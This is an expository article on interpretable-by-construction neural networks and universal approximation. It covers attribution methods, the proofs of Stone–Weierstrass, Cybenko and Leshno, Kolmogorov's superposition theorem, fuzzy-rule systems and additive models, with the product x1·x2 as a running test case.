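# Interpretable-by-construction neural networks and their universal approximation properties

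## Networks built to be read, and what universal approximation means

An interpretable-by-construction neural network has a mathematical form that shows how the inputs affect the output, so a person can read the trained model directly, without a second method to explain it. Such designs include sums of curves with one curve per input, continued fractions (fractions whose denominators contain further fractions) and networks with a learned curve on every connection. Each design restricts the network's form, which may leave it unable to represent functions that an ordinary network handles easily. The standard mathematical check is universal approximation, the property that a family of models can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

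The ordinary network in this comparison is the multilayer perceptron. It takes a list of numbers called features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction. With two features and one hidden layer it computes

f(x1, x2) = a1·σ(u1·x1 + v1·x2 + b1) + … + am·σ(um·x1 + vm·x2 + bm).

Each term is a neuron. It forms a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation function, to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) calls the number of neurons m the width and the number of hidden layers, each fed by the one before, the depth. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the predictions fit a set of examples, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them slightly in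 the direction that lowers the error.

This formula is hard to read even though every part of it is visible. With two features and 100 neurons, it has 400 adjustable numbers. Every feature enters every neuron, and the effect of raising x1 depends on which neurons are active, so nobody can see that effect by looking at the weights.

### Explaining a finished network, or choosing a form that can be read

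One response is to train the network anyway and explain it afterwards. A separate method produces this post hoc explanation from the finished model, for instance by colouring the pixels of an image according to how much they mattered. Puri, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025), who propose a network made of continued fractions in *CoFrNets*, remark that research has focused mostly on such explanations and much less on readable architectures.

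Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that agreed with the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary; a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

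The fidelity argument applies best to explanations that are models built to imitate the network. Some post hoc methods instead compute an exact property of the network, such as its slope at one input, but that property leaves out too much. Rudin makes this point about image heat maps, which can look nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". A restricted form also does not guarantee a readable model, since a person cannot take in a sum of 5,000 simple terms. Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain and has no all-purpose definition.

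### Interactions, and three things called attribution

Some functions are easy to read because each feature acts on its own. In 3·x1 + x2², raising x1 by one adds 3 whatever the value of x2. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) defines x1 and x2 as interacting if the change in output from changing x1 depends on the value of x2. If a smooth function's mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 is zero everywhere, the two features don't interact, and the function splits into a sum of a part without x1 and a part without x2.

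A feature attribution is a number or curve that shows how much a feature contributes to or influences the output. This definition covers at least three different quantities, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of two investments, x1 and x2, that grow over ten years into a total capital of C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. An investor who puts $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2 ends with $115,000. The contribution of a feature is the part of the output that it accounts for, here $105,000 for x1 and $10,000 for x2. The gradient is the change in output per unit change in the feature, here 1.05 for x1 and 10 for x2. The two measures rank the features in opposite orders, and both are correct, because x1 produced most of the money but the next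 dollar is better invested in x2.

A global ranking orders the features by their importance over a whole dataset, so it depends on the data as well as the model. For a linear term, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* multiplies the size of the coefficient by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies in the data. If x1 has a standard deviation of $20,000 across many investors and x2 has one of $500, the scores are 21,000 and 5,000, and x1 comes first. If every investor instead puts exactly $100,000 into x1, its score drops to zero and x2 comes first, although the formula is the same and x1 still supplies $105,000 of each investor's capital.

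With curved functions, gradients and contributions can disagree completely. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) give the example of sin(x1) + cos(x2) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, but the contributions are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, because sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1. They also point out that the units differ, since a contribution has the units of the output and a gradient has units of output per unit of input.

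Their example also shows that a contribution always has to be measured against something. They credit x2 with the whole value of its term. If contributions were instead measured as the change in output from a baseline input of (0, 0), both features would be credited with nothing, because the input is the baseline. Gradients need no baseline, but they can miss a feature's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat beyond x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, though the feature is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) accordingly classes plain gradients as measures of sensitivity, unsuited to stating what a feature did to a particular prediction.

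The terminology is unsettled, especially the words "local" and "global". Mamalakis and colleagues call a method local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it covers all samples. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient local and the contribution global, even when both concern one prediction. The terms "contribution", "gradient" and "global ranking" avoid this ambiguity.

### Universal approximation, step by step

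The definition begins with a region of possible inputs that is bounded, so that it fits inside some box, and closed, so that it includes its own edge. The unit square, with x1 and x2 both between 0 and 1 inclusive, is an example. If the region is not closed, a continuous function can grow without limit near a missing point, as 1/x does between 0 and 1 with 0 left out, and no ordinary network can stay close to it there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that requiring a network to stay close to a function over an unbounded region is also usually too strong, unless one limits how the functions may grow.

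The measure of error is the largest gap between model and target anywhere in the region, which is much stricter than an average. For example, approximating x1·x2 on the unit square by its mean, 1/4, gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.22 but a largest error of 0.75, at the corner (1, 1). Trained networks show the same pattern. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, fitted a network to 1,000 samples of a wiggly one-variable function and got an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, nearly seventy times as much.

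A family of functions is dense among the continuous functions on the region if, for every continuous target g and every tolerance ε > 0, the family contains some f whose largest error against g on the region is at most ε. Such a family is called a universal approximator. The rational numbers are dense among the real numbers in the same way. For example, no fraction equals √2, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Multilayer perceptrons of unlimited width are universal approximators for almost any activation function in use, but linear regression is not. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes linear regression as a specialised tool for linear relationships and neural networks as a universal one.

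In universal approximation, the target and the tolerance are fixed first, and the model may depend on both. No single width works for every target, so universality is a property of the whole family of models, including the very large ones. If the models in a family are readable only when they are small, and the family is universal only because it also includes huge ones, it may not have a single model that is both readable and accurate.

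### What universality leaves open

Size is the most obvious gap. A simple way to approximate a function is to cut the region into small cells and store one value per cell. If the function changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, approximating it to within ε takes roughly (ρ/ε)^d cells, where d is the number of features. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 cells for two features and 10^20 for ten. Zhao calls this construction essentially a lookup table and adds that the exponential growth is inherent to the problem, because a function that is merely continuous can vary independently in each small part of the region. Better rates require the target function to have more structure.

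Training may also fail to find a good model even when one exists. In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) trained ReLU networks on functions for which theory guarantees excellent approximations. The networks typically could not get beyond four digits of accuracy even on very smooth functions, where a polynomial-based method reliably reached six or seven. Adcock and Dexter also proved that some network and training procedure would match the polynomial method, so the problem seems to be standard training, not what networks can represent. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for certain standard training problems, a near-optimal network exists but no randomised algorithm can compute it with probability better than 1/2.

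Learning a network from samples can also take an impractical amount of data. Berner and colleagues considered ReLU networks with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights bounded by 2. They showed that to recover every network of a given architecture of this kind to within 1/1024 everywhere, any algorithm would need more sampled values than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, reach a similar conclusion for functions that small networks approximate extremely well. However fast the error falls as the network grows, the guaranteed largest error cannot fall faster than about N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of input features. With ten features, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

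These are worst-case results for the largest error. Berner and colleagues note that if a small average error is enough, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The results also do not rule out better performance from algorithms that build in knowledge about the target. Restricting a network to a readable form is one way to build in such knowledge, and it should help when the target has that form.

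Finally, the definition does not cover inputs outside the region. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin once outside the training data. They proved this for very wide networks with one hidden layer and observed it at other depths and widths. Such a network can match x1·x2 closely on the unit square and still fail badly beyond it. Along the diagonal, the product grows as t² while the network's output grows only in proportion to t, so the gap between them grows without limit. Smooth activations are harder to predict. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a network with the activation GELU, a smoothed ReLU, that diverged on both sides of the data, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

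### The product x1·x2

The product of two features, x1 and x2, on the unit square is a good test case for readable designs. It is easy to understand as the area of a rectangle with sides x1 and x2. It is also continuous on a closed, bounded region, so every universal family must be able to approximate it. But it consists only of an interaction. Its slope in x1 is x2, which is 0 along one edge of the square and 1 along the opposite edge, so no single curve can describe the effect of x1. Some readable designs cannot accurately fit a function with only an interaction term. Puri and colleagues cite LassoNet, a feature-selecting network that allows a feature into an interaction only if it also selects that feature on its own.

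Attribution is also awkward here, because one number per feature cannot represent an interaction. At the point (0.9, 0.1) the output is 0.09. The gradient is 0.1 for x1 and 0.9 for x2, nine times as large. One method of measuring contributions, discussed by Ancona and colleagues, sets a feature to zero and records the drop in the output. The drop is 0.09 for either feature, so the two contributions add up to twice the output. Another method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance moved in that feature. From a baseline of zero it gives 0.045 to each feature, which adds up correctly, but only because it splits the joint effect equally. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied can correctly give the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly.

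A multilayer perceptron can approximate the product x1·x2 to any tolerance, but a person cannot tell from its weights that it is computing a product. The expression x1·x2 is readable but represents only one function. For every design between these two, the question is whether its form is rich enough to capture the product and other continuous functions while a person can still read the particular model that does so.

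## 1957–1993: How networks were proved able to approximate any function

A multilayer perceptron with one input feature can approximate any continuous curve by adding up steps. Suppose its activation function is a sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. A very large input weight turns the S into almost a vertical step. A sum of steps of suitable heights is a staircase, and a fine enough staircase stays close to any continuous curve. In Mukherjee and Talukdar's proof, each step takes one neuron, so the network needs about as many neurons as a one-feature lookup table needs cells.

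Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same mechanism with bumps, each the difference of two steps. This construction does not carry over to two features. Each neuron depends on x1 and x2 only through one weighted sum, so its step runs straight across the whole unit square, and the difference of two parallel steps is a long strip instead of a bump. A bump needs x1 to be near one value and x2 near another at the same time, which is an interaction. The hard part of proving universality is producing such interactions from a plain sum of neurons.

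### The Stone–Weierstrass theorem

In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. Marshall Stone later generalised the result to other families of functions. Let K be a closed, bounded region and let A be a family of continuous functions on K. Suppose that

- A is closed under sums and products: adding or multiplying two members, or multiplying a member by a number, gives another member;
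- A contains the constant functions;
- A separates points: for any two different points of K, some member of A takes different values at them.

Then A is dense among the continuous functions on K.

It is easy to see why separation matters. The polynomials in x² on the interval from −1 to 1 include the constants and are closed under sums and products, but each of them has the same value at −0.5 and 0.5, so none can get close to a function that differs there. Constants matter for a similar reason. Polynomials without a constant term all equal 0 at x = 0. (It is enough that at every point some member is non-zero, and some textbooks state the theorem that way.)

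Closure under products is usually the difficult condition. Linear functions a + b·x1 + c·x2 meet all the others, but the product of x1 and x2 is not linear. Polynomials in x1 and x2 meet every condition, so they are dense on the unit square. The theorem is convenient because it only requires checking these properties of the family, not building an approximation to a particular target. For the same reason, it gives no information about how large the approximating model must be.

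### Turning products of neurons into sums

A one-layer sigmoid network fails the product condition, since the product of two sigmoids is not in general a finite sum of sigmoids. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) therefore allowed each term of the network to be a product of several neurons, which makes the family closed under products. A neuron whose weights are all zero supplies the constants. To separate two points p and q, they picked two numbers s and t at which the activation function has different values, and chose the weights so that the weighted sum equals s at p and t at q. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem then implies that these sums of products are universal for every continuous activation that is not constant.

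They then removed the products again. If the activation is the cosine, the identity

cos a · cos b = ½·cos(a + b) + ½·cos(a − b)

replaces a product of two neurons with a sum of two neurons, because a + b and a − b are again weighted sums of the features plus a constant. (The paper misprints the identity, but the argument only needs a product to become a sum.) Applying the identity repeatedly removes every product, so ordinary one-layer cosine networks are universal.

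The remaining problem involves only one variable. On any bounded interval, a cosine is the sum of finitely many shifted copies of a particular sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 along half a cosine wave. A staircase built from any other non-decreasing sigmoid approximates this cosine-shaped sigmoid. The result therefore holds for all non-decreasing sigmoids, including those with jumps.

Researchers have used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem to prove networks universal since 1989. That year, Cybenko pointed out in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that the theorem applies directly to sine and cosine networks and to exponential networks, where e^a · e^b = e^(a+b). The proofs all use the same theorem and differ in how products arise in each network design, so that is where any later proof, including the 2021 proof for continued-fraction networks, could be new.

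### Cybenko's argument by contradiction

Cybenko's own main proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem and needs no products. In ordinary space, if a set of vectors does not span the space, some non-zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives the counterpart for functions: if a family is closed under sums and constant multiples but is not dense, some non-zero linear test returns 0 for every member. By the Riesz representation theorem, every such test on the continuous functions on the unit square is an integral against a signed measure, which distributes positive and negative weight over the square. To prove such a family dense, it is therefore enough to show that only the zero measure gives 0 for every member.

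Linear functions show what happens when a family is not dense. Put a weight of +1 on the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a weight of −1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1). The test is then

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1),

which equals 0 for every linear function and 1 for the product x1·x2. If a linear function were within e of the product at all four corners, the two test results could differ by at most 4e. They differ by 1, so e is at least 1/4. The measure proves that linear functions cannot approximate the product and also gives a lower bound on the error.

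Suppose that every sigmoid neuron, whatever its weights and constant, has an integral of zero against some signed measure μ. Multiplying a neuron's weights and constant by larger and larger numbers brings its output closer to a step function, which is 1 on one side of a line and 0 on the other. The measure must therefore assign zero to the part of the square on either side of any line and, by subtraction, to every strip between two parallel lines. A wave such as cos(w1·x1 + w2·x2) is constant along parallel lines, so a function that is constant on each of many thin strips approximates it. The wave's integral against μ is therefore also zero, and the same is true of sine waves. These integrals, taken over all waves, make up the Fourier transform of μ. Only the zero measure has a Fourier transform that is zero everywhere, so μ is zero and the networks are dense.

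Near its end, the published proof relied on the false claim that finite staircases can approximate every bounded function on the line. No finite staircase can approximate a cosine along an infinite line. In a correction published under the same title, Cybenko (1992) thanks Raymond Melton for finding an error in this lemma and supplying a valid proof. The proof is easy to repair because, for inputs in the unit square, the weighted sum stays within a bounded interval, where a fine staircase does approximate the cosine. Mukherjee and Talukdar's 2026 survey still contains the false claim, though the theorem is unaffected.

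Cybenko's method works for any family closed under sums and constant multiples, so it applies more widely than Stone–Weierstrass. Because his proof is by contradiction, however, it doesn't produce a network. Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, says that the 1989 proofs in general are elegant but give little insight into how to construct an approximation.

### Which activation functions work

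Neither result covers ReLU, which grows without limit and so is not a sigmoid. Hornik (1991) extended the theorem to every activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant, which still excludes ReLU. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, then studied activations that are bounded on every bounded interval and jump only on a negligible set of points. They proved that networks with one hidden layer and such an activation are universal if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. Mukherjee and Talukdar note that Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, traces this result to work by Schwartz in 1944.

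One-layer networks with a polynomial activation are not universal. If the activation has degree k, every neuron is a polynomial of degree at most k in the features, and so is any sum of neurons, however many there are. A network with the activation t² can represent x1·x2 exactly, but it cannot approximate x1³ to arbitrary accuracy. One-layer ReLU networks are universal, but each is piecewise linear, so none equals x1·x2 exactly, and they need more and more neurons as the tolerance shrinks. Whether a family is universal is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles a particular function.

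For the other direction, take first a smooth activation σ and a single feature x. The expression

[σ((w + h)·x + b) − σ(w·x + b)] / h

is a network with two neurons. As h shrinks, it approaches the derivative with respect to the weight w, which is x·σ′(w·x + b). Setting w = 0 leaves x times the constant σ′(b). Taking k derivatives in the same way gives x^k times the k-th derivative of σ at b. Because σ is not a polynomial, for every k there is some b at which that derivative is non-zero, and dividing by it leaves x^k. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x and hence every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, that covers every continuous function of one variable.

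An activation with corners or jumps has no such derivatives, so Leshno and colleagues smooth it by averaging shifted copies. A finite sum of shifted copies approximates this average, so networks can approximate the smoothed activation too. If any smoothed version is not a polynomial, the derivative argument applies to it. Leshno and colleagues prove that if all smoothed versions are polynomials, their degrees have a common upper limit, and the original activation must then be a polynomial too. Smoothing ReLU gives a curve that is flat on the left and has slope 1 on the right, so it is not a polynomial.

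The constant b inside each neuron is essential for some activation functions. Leshno and colleagues give the example of sin(w·x) without a constant. Every sum of such neurons takes opposite values at x and −x, so it cannot approximate cos(x) on the interval from −1 to 1. These neurons also cannot approximate the product of two features on the square where both run from −1 to 1. The product equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the network's values at those two points are negatives of each other, so the error is at least 1 at one of them. For the exponential, the constant makes no difference, because e^(w·x + b) is a constant multiple of e^(w·x).

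Leshno and colleagues also remark that, for some continuous activations, one neuron is enough to approximate any continuous function of one variable on any interval. Such an activation can be built by taking a countable set of curves that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function and placing scaled copies of them one after another along the real line. Setting the neuron's weight and constant then selects the right copy. The neuron is useless in practice and unreadable, since all the complexity has moved into the activation. The number of parts in a network is therefore a poor measure of its complexity unless one also knows how complicated each part is.

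### Powers of weighted sums

Leshno and colleagues extend the proof from one feature to several using ridge functions, which are one-variable functions applied to a weighted sum of the features. Sums of ridge functions are dense, and neurons can approximate each ridge function separately because it depends on only one number. They remark that approximating with ridge functions seems to be the harder part of the problem.

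Powers show why it is possible at all. For the running example,

x1·x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4.

Expanding the squares cancels x1² and x2² and leaves 4·x1·x2 to divide by 4. At (0.9, 0.1) it gives (1 − 0.64)/4 = 0.09. The formula contains no multiplication of one feature by another, only weighted sums, a one-variable function and addition. The same works for three features:

24·x1·x2·x3 = (x1 + x2 + x3)³ − (x1 + x2 − x3)³ − (x1 − x2 + x3)³ − (−x1 + x2 + x3)³.

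For two features x1 and x2 and any degree k, expanding (x1 + c·x2)^k for k + 1 different numbers c gives k + 1 linear equations in the same k + 1 terms, x1^k, x1^(k−1)·x2 and so on up to x2^k. The coefficients form a Vandermonde matrix, apart from constant factors, so the equations have a unique solution and each term is a linear combination of powers of weighted sums. Similar identities hold for more features. Every polynomial is therefore a linear combination of powers of weighted sums, and polynomials are dense.

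Together with the derivative argument, the identity gives a small network for the product. For a smooth activation, σ(b + h·t) + σ(b − h·t) is close to 2·σ(b) + h²·t²·σ″(b) when h is small. Using this once with t = x1 + x2 and once with t = x1 − x2, and subtracting, gives

x1·x2 ≈ [σ(b + h·(x1 + x2)) + σ(b − h·(x1 + x2)) − σ(b + h·(x1 − x2)) − σ(b − h·(x1 − x2))] / (4·h²·σ″(b)).

Four neurons are enough for any tolerance. With the standard sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)), b = 1 and h = 0.1, the largest error on the unit square is about 0.0045. The output weights have magnitudes of about 275, and the four neurons' contributions nearly cancel. Making h ten times smaller makes the error about a hundred times smaller but the weights a hundred times larger, at roughly 27,500. Gradient descent is unlikely to find weights that make the contributions cancel so precisely.

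The formula is also only partly readable. Its two curves are simple parabolas, but they show the effects of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 rather than of x1 and x2. If x1 is age and x2 is blood pressure, a doctor could not interpret their difference.

Universality also requires many different weighted sums. Leshno and colleagues consider networks whose weight vectors must be multiples of vectors from a fixed set of directions. With a non-polynomial activation, such networks are universal exactly when no non-zero homogeneous polynomial (one whose terms all have the same degree) is zero on the whole set. If the only directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron uses one feature, the polynomial w1·w2 is zero on both, and universality fails. It fails for every finite set of directions, because we can choose a linear factor that is zero on each direction and multiply these factors to get a polynomial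 that is zero on all of them. A readable model with a short, fixed list of projections is therefore not universal, even if it can represent the product of two features exactly.

### Kolmogorov's superposition theorem

All of these results concern approximation, but in 1957 Andrei Kolmogorov had proved something that looks much stronger, an exact formula for every continuous function. The background was the thirteenth problem David Hilbert posed in 1900. As Kurkova describes it, Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built by adding and nesting functions of two variables. Vladimir Arnold refuted this, and Kolmogorov went further by showing that functions of one variable and addition are enough.

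For n features, each between 0 and 1, the theorem gives

f(x1, …, xn) = Σ(q = 1 to 2n + 1) g_q( h_1q(x1) + h_2q(x2) + … + h_nq(xn) ).

With two features, the formula has five terms, each of the form g_q(h_1q(x1) + h_2q(x2)). The ten inner functions h are continuous, increasing and the same for every f. Only the five outer functions g depend on f. Without the outer functions, the formula would be a sum of one curve per feature, with no interactions between features.

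In Kurkova's explanation of the construction, each inner function is like a staircase with long flat steps and short steep slopes between them. If x1 and x2 both lie on flat steps, the sum h_1q(x1) + h_2q(x2) is constant on a small box around the point (x1, x2). One can choose the step heights so that each box has a different sum, which serves as its address. The outer function maps each address to the value of f at some point in that box.

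This fails at points where a feature lies on a slope, so a single term is not enough. The construction uses 2n + 1 staircases per feature, shifted so that any value of a feature falls on a slope in at most one of them. With two features, at most two of the five terms can be wrong at any point. Because most of the terms are correct, the sum reduces the largest error by a fixed factor. Repeating the construction on the remaining error, with ever finer steps, makes the formula exact in the limit. In that limit, the inner functions are strictly increasing curves with fractal graphs.

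The product can be written more simply, using the formula with two squares. Halverson compares this formula with Kolmogorov's theorem. It has the same nested shape but only two terms, both smooth. Its inner functions were chosen for the product alone, whereas in Kolmogorov's theorem the same inner functions have to work for every continuous function.

### The dispute over its use for networks

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed Kolmogorov's theorem as a foundation for neural networks, because its formula looks like a network with two hidden layers. Girosi and Poggio replied in *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant* (1989). They explained their reasons in a longer memo that year, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*.

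One reason is that the inner functions vary too wildly for a network, which has to give similar outputs for similar inputs if it is to generalise from examples and tolerate noise. Smoother functions cannot replace them in general, because Anatoli Vitushkin showed in 1954 that differentiable one-variable functions are not enough to represent every function of several variables. The other reason is that a trainable network has fixed units with adjustable parameters, whereas Kolmogorov's outer functions have no fixed form. Describing one takes at least as many bits as describing f, so learning it is no easier than learning f. Poggio and Girosi concluded that a stable and usable exact representation seems hopeless, but left open the possibility of approximate ones.

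Others raised similar objections. Funahashi, who published another proof of universality in 1989, noted that the units in Kolmogorov's network do not use a sigmoid chosen in advance. Hornik and colleagues pointed out that practitioners fix the activation function and add units until the fit is good enough, and that Kolmogorov's theorem cannot explain why this works.

Kurkova replied by approximating the target function instead of representing it exactly. Rough functions of this kind are limits of smooth ones, and the construction only needs the inner functions to have prescribed values on finitely many intervals. Between those intervals they can take almost any values, as long as they remain bounded. Finite sums of sigmoids can therefore replace both the inner and the outer functions, which gives an ordinary network with two hidden layers and adjustable parameters. This answers both objections,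 because the functions are now smooth and have a fixed form.

But the reply gives up the theorem's most attractive feature, its small and fixed number of parts. Kurkova estimates that, for n features, n·m·(m + 1) units are enough in the first hidden layer and m²·(m + 1)^n in the second, where m grows as the tolerance shrinks. For m = 21 and two features, that is 924 and 213,444 units. For ten features, it is 4,620 and about 10^16. The second layer grows exponentially with the number of features because the construction is a lookup table with a clever system of addresses. Nakamura, Mines and Kreinovich (1993) similarly point out in *Guaranteed Intervals for Kolmogorov's Theorem (and Their Possible Relation to Neural Networks)* that Kurkova's algorithm guarantees a given accuracy only by adding neurons. Kurkova also acknowledges that one hidden layer was already known to be enough, and defends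 the approach mainly because it is direct and gives explicit estimates.

The two sides were mostly answering different questions. Girosi and Poggio were right that nobody can train the exact formula, and Kurkova was right that its structure leads to a valid approximation theorem. Neither result makes the structure readable. In Kurkova's construction, the outer function maps each box's address to a value of f, and a person cannot read the effect of x1 from its graph.

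Roughness also appears in practice. In *Singularity Formation*, Wang (2026) fitted a smooth function of four features with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a 2024 design with a learned curve on every connection. A two-layer network, as in Kolmogorov's formula, learned strongly oscillating curves, while a three-layer network learned smooth ones. Letting the curves adapt to the target and adding layers can therefore avoid the roughness for some functions, but Kolmogorov's theorem does not guarantee this.

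### Fuzzy rules, an early readable design

While these general theorems were appearing, engineers were already using fuzzy-rule systems, which were designed to be readable. A fuzzy-rule system consists of rules such as "if x1 is high and x2 is high, the output is 1". A membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a value counts as high. In a common version, a rule's strength is the product of the memberships in its "if" part, and the system's output is the average of the rules' outputs, weighted by their strengths.

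Such a system can compute the running example, the product x1·x2, exactly. On the unit square, let each feature x be high to degree x and low to degree 1 − x. The system has four rules, which output 1 if x1 is high and x2 is high, and 0 for the other three combinations. The four rule strengths always add up to 1, and the first rule has strength x1·x2, so the system's output is x1·x2. A person can also read the interaction from the first rule, because the word "and" expresses it.

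In *Fuzzy basis functions, universal approximation, and orthogonal least-squares learning*, Wang and Mendel (1992) used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem to prove that these fuzzy systems are universal approximators. They write the system as a weighted sum of fuzzy basis functions, one for each rule. The output is the sum of the weighted rule strengths divided by the sum of the unweighted strengths. With Gaussian membership functions, the theorem's conditions can be checked directly. Adding or multiplying two such fractions over a common denominator produces products of Gaussians, and the product of two Gaussians in the same feature is a Gaussian times a constant. If membership functions may include such constants, the result is another fuzzy system. Giving every rule the same output yields a constant function, and it is easy to construct a system with different outputs at two given points. The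 products come from the "and" in the rules, so no trick with cosines or squares is necessary.

People can write the rules as well as read them, which lets them put knowledge into a trained model more directly than most other designs allow. Wang and Mendel approximated a controller for a ball rolling on a tilting beam, and in simulation the control improved when they added some common-sense rules.

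Fuzzy systems become hard to interpret as the number of rules grows. If each feature has five labels, from "very low" to "very high", covering all combinations of two features takes 25 rules, but ten features take almost ten million. The universality proof allows as many rules as necessary, but a person can read perhaps a few dozen. During training, gradient descent can also shift the membership functions until "low" and "medium" overlap almost completely or change places, so that the labels no longer describe what the model does.

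Much later research tried to make fuzzy systems readable again, either by restricting how far the membership functions could move or by removing rules. Wang and Mendel had already used a least-squares procedure in 1992 to keep only the most significant basis functions. Yen and Wang (1999), in *Simplifying Fuzzy Rule-Based Models Using Orthogonal Transformation Methods*, compared several methods for choosing rules and still described identifying redundant rules as difficult.

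## 1986–2015: Additive models and what they cannot represent

The rules in a fuzzy system multiply with every added feature. An additive model avoids this by giving each feature one curve and adding the curves up, so ten features need only ten curves. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, gave the design its general form:

g(E[y]) = s0 + s1(x1) + s2(x2) + … + sn(xn).

Here E[y] is the average outcome for cases with the given features, s0 is a constant, and each shape function s_j can be any smooth curve. The link function g is chosen to suit the kind of outcome. For a quantity such as a price, g usually leaves its input unchanged. For a probability p, the usual choice is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number, so every sum of curves corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

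Hastie and Tibshirani centre each shape function so that it averages zero over the data. Otherwise, one could add 5 to s1 and subtract 5 from s2, which would change both curves but no prediction. After centring, s_j(x_j) is the amount by which feature j moves the prediction from a common baseline. The model computes each prediction by adding these amounts to the baseline, so they are contributions in the strict sense.

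### Backfitting

A scatterplot smoother draws a curve through a cloud of points, for instance by fitting a short straight line around each point. Smoothing against many features at once works badly, because in many dimensions most points have few close neighbours. Backfitting, the standard way to fit an additive model, only ever smooths against one feature:

1. Set s0 to the average outcome and every shape function to zero.
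2. Take one feature, and subtract s0 and all the other shape functions from the outcomes. The remainder is the partial residual.
3. Smooth the partial residual against that feature. The result is the feature's new shape function.
4. Do the same for each of the other features, and repeat the whole cycle until the squared error stops falling.

Suppose the outcome is exactly x1·x2 and the data cover the unit square evenly. The average outcome is 1/4, so the first partial residual for x1 is x1·x2 − 1/4. For any fixed x1, x2 averages 1/2, and smoothing gives s1(x1) = x1/2 − 1/4. The partial residual for x2 is then x1·x2 − x1/2, which smooths to s2(x2) = x2/2 − 1/4. A second cycle changes nothing, and the fitted model is

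f(x1, x2) = 1/4 + (x1/2 − 1/4) + (x2/2 − 1/4) = x1/2 + x2/2 − 1/4.

At (0.9, 0.1), the baseline is 0.25, x1 contributes +0.20 and x2 contributes −0.20. These terms fully explain the model's prediction of 0.25, but the prediction is wrong because the true product is 0.09.

Yes-or-no outcomes are coded as zeros and ones, so curves on the log-odds scale cannot be meaningfully subtracted from them. Hastie and Tibshirani therefore replace each outcome y with η + (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), where η is the current prediction in log-odds and p is the corresponding probability. They run backfitting on these values with weights p(1 − p), update the predictions and repeat.

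One of their examples predicted five-year survival for 306 breast cancer patients from age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes. Replacing straight lines with curves reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 328.75 to 308.22. An earlier hand-built model reached 302.30 with slightly fewer parameters, and one of its terms was the product of age and year of operation.

### The corner test

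No additive model can approximate x1·x2 closely, however flexible its curves. The four-corner test that ruled out linear functions rules out additive ones too. For any f(x1, x2) = s0 + s1(x1) + s2(x2), consider the corner sum

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

An additive model of two inputs has the form f(x1, x2) = s0 + s1(x1) + s2(x2). The sum f(0,0) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(1,1) is therefore 0, because s0, s1(0), s1(1), s2(0) and s2(1) each occur equally often with a plus and a minus sign. For the product x1x2, the same sum is 1, so the model's error must be at least 1/4 at one or more of the four points. Additive models therefore cannot approximate every continuous function, which means they are not universal.

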